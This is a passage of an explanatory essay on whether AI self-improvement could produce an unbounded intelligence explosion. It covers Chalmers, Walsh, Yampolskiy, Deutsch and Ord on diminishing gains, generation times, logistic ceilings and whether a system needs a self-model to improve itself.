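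The argument is stronger for collectives than for single systems. A thousand copies of a robot that can't fold a fitted sheet could try a thousand methods at once and share any that worked. The gain would be smaller if the copies all had the same blind spot, or if they spent most of their time coordinating. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that researchers understand such collectives poorly. They also think progress with current methods might reach its limits by the end of this decade, perhaps partly because developers run out of high-quality text.

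### Speed, memory and understanding

David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, thinks machines could exceed people in speed and memory but not in what they can understand. He argues in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *David Deutsch*, that a brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory, and that people can get more of both from the same technology that makes the machines fast. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he adds that if something remained beyond human understanding even with that help, part of the world would be inexplicable. He considers that idea no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

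Some readers in that discussion reply that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. A brain with finite memory can't hold a theory above a certain size. A person can also carry out every step of a calculation without understanding it. One reader says he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten but would have had no idea why they mattered.

The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, cited a literacy survey showing that 21 to 24 per cent of American adults can't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the right knowledge and culture, because he attributes a difference this common to the mind's software, not its hardware. But if he is right, two minds with the same potential can still differ enormously in what they can do.

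Walsh argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, because a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks. Yampolskiy replies that a dog might learn chess with thousands of years of training, and that nobody will know until someone simulates one. Deutsch guesses that even an ape's brain could run the program of a human mind. All three positions are compatible with the view that a fast machine also needs the right program to be intelligent.

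Deutsch's claim would limit how incomprehensible machines could become, but it doesn't set a ceiling on intelligence in the sense of performance. Suppose a machine finds in a day a proof that a person with pencil and paper would need ten thousand years to find. The machine performs far better, even if the person could eventually understand every line.

### When each gain is smaller than the last

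In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a chain of steps. In Yampolskiy's summary, if each system can produce a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. This assumes that a system's ability to design its successor grows in proportion to its intelligence. With a gain of 20 per cent per generation, the tenth successor would be about six times as capable as the original. But the chain stops at any system that can't produce a better one, and it can also continue forever with only a small total improvement.

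Walsh shows how a system could keep improving itself forever without reaching a certain level. Suppose it starts at level 1, its first improvement adds 0.5, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before. Its level rises to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, but never reaches 2.

Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the first improvement adds 1, the second a half, the third a third and so on, the total eventually exceeds any number. This is correct, but the growth is so slow that an observer could easily mistake it for a ceiling. The total passes 10 only at the 12,367th improvement, which would take about 237 years at one improvement a week.

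Genewein and colleagues are cautious about the opposite case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising as the system improves. They call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, and cite a 2024 paper by David Thorstad.

### How long each round takes

Ord examines what would have to happen for growth to be that explosive. Many models of self-improvement, borrowed from economics, use the equation

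d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *A* is capability, *t* is time, and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially. If *r* is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The models are meant to describe growth only until some limit takes over.

In the equation, every improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, a system has to go through a round of work, such as designing and training a successor, before it benefits. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. With *k* = 1 and *r* = 2, a system at level 1 would become infinitely capable after one year. If the same rule applied only once a year, the system would reach level 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 over the next three years. This growth is extremely fast, but the level is always finite, because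 only a finite number of rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

Ord proves that when improvement comes in rounds, capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If both conditions hold, even small gains are enough.

With Yampolskiy's shrinking gains, how fast the level rises depends on how long each round takes. Suppose the first round takes a week, the second half a week, the third a third of a week and so on. The times then shrink in proportion to the gains, so the level rises by about one a week and passes 10 after ten weeks instead of 237 years. If the rounds shorten only slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 weeks, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 weeks, and the level passes every finite number in that time.

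In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers, and so double their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. No real process could keep speeding up this way. If factories needed three months to produce new chips, for example, no doubling could take less time than that. After four years, five doublings would have made computers 32 times as fast. From then on, their speed would grow exponentially at a constant rate, increasing 16-fold each year.

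Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. Some rounds of improvement can take seconds, such as when a system rewrites the software that connects a model to its tools. But he expects such changes to soon stop producing improvements if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

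He therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, the growth rate stays high but constant, and growth flattens only much later, as capability approaches a ceiling. Progress could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research only ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

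### Six ceilings and how they would look from below

Ord lists six kinds of limit that could end the growth. The last column of the table adds what would raise each one.

| Limit on | Ord's reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner must do experiments, can lose an unfair game and can't predict some chaotic systems | Nothing |
| Intelligence for given resources | The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow | More matter and energy |
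| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows | Another technology |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computation poorly | Another kind of program |
| Training data | Existing data lack much information, especially what people can't put into words | New data |
| The starting system | The first system may have weaknesses that stop its progress early | A better first system |

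Ord warns that self-improvement could stop far below the limit of intelligence itself. People who discuss it sometimes assume that it would stop only at that limit, and so they imagine a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine. Two intelligence explosions that began with different systems might also end at different levels.

A standard way to model growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation,

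d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*,

where *K* is the ceiling. The first term on the right is ordinary exponential growth. The second slows it by a fraction *A*/*K*, which is tiny at first and reaches 1 at the ceiling, where growth stops. For a system at level 1, a ceiling of 100 slows growth by 1 per cent, and a ceiling of 10,000 slows it by 0.01 per cent.

The next table shows the resulting levels for a system that would double every year if it had no ceiling.

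| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 126 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 929 | 1,024 |

After one year, the levels under the two ceilings differ by only 1 per cent. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't reveal the lower ceiling, because a system with no ceiling and a growth rate 1.4 per cent lower would be at the same level. Real measurements, such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, are much less precise. The difference would be obvious by year seven, but the system with the lower ceiling would then be more than halfway to that ceiling.

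Growth slows gradually under the logistic equation, but in Ord's more general version the slowdown can be negligible until the system is close to the ceiling, so there might be even less warning. The slowdown might also have nothing to do with approaching perfection. A system could become so large and complicated that each further change caused as many problems as it solved, even though a simpler design could have gone further.

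Early data are equally unreliable as evidence of an explosion without limit. Suppose a system improves by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. On the usual economic model, a rising growth rate means that capability will eventually become infinite. But if this pattern continued for a year, the system would be about 310 times as capable as at the start, and its capability would never become infinite however long the pattern lasted. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would provide information that capability scores don't.

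### Whether self-improvement needs a self-model

An AI system could improve itself without understanding itself, just as engineers design better chips without knowing how their own neurons work. It could change the code that trains its successor, train a small test version, and keep the change if the scores improved. It would need to know a lot about training, but no more about itself than it would need to improve another company's model. If a machine did have to understand itself in order to improve itself, the limits on self-prediction might also limit this kind of growth.

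Ord's examples of AI helping with AI research fit this description, although he calls them minor. AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. By 2026, it was also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Faster matrix multiplication benefits almost every neural network, including the kind that discovered it, but a system can discover it by knowing arithmetic, without knowing anything about itself.

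These examples also weaken one of Walsh's arguments. He distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to improve one's own intelligence, and notes that people learn a particular skill much more easily than they become better at learning. In 2016, he added that deep learning algorithms had not improved themselves and that every advance had taken people hard work. Yampolskiy replies that a machine superior to people in every field would also be superior at AI research. He still considers this probably the strongest of Walsh's objections, because nobody knows whether intelligence can be improved in this way.

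OpenAI's data for 2026 give each of them some support, because its agents were completing more research tasks but still had trouble with research judgement. People can have good judgement without being able to inspect their own brains, so this weakness isn't evidence that the agents lacked a self-model.

The best reply is that trial and error may work only while easy improvements remain. Suppose a system has a hundred adjustable parts, and the next improvement requires changing four of them together. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose the four. At one experiment an hour, testing them all would take about 450 years, while a researcher who understood how the parts interact might need to test only a few. Yampolskiy describes a "complexity barrier" to this kind of understanding. People have access to their own source code, DNA, but don't understand how it produces their intelligence.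 He thinks it isn't obvious how far above human ability a machine would have to be before it could understand its own code better than people understand theirs.

This is a good reason to expect a detailed model of the system's design to become more valuable as improvements become harder to find. However, the machine could get that model without introspection, by studying a copy of itself from the outside and recording every number in the copy's memory as it ran. The proofs about self-prediction wouldn't prevent this, since the copy's behaviour need not depend on what the machine predicts about it. A model of its own abilities could also help the machine choose which experiments to try, but the main harm from a poor one would be wasted effort. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled open conjectures despite its poor forecasts.

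Researchers could test whether introspection helps an AI system improve itself. They could ask one group of AI agents to improve a copy of their own model, and a second group, built on a different but equally capable model, to improve that same copy. Both groups would have the same code, documentation, measurements and computing budget. If the first group made more progress, and the result held when the two models swapped roles, that would be evidence that introspection helps.
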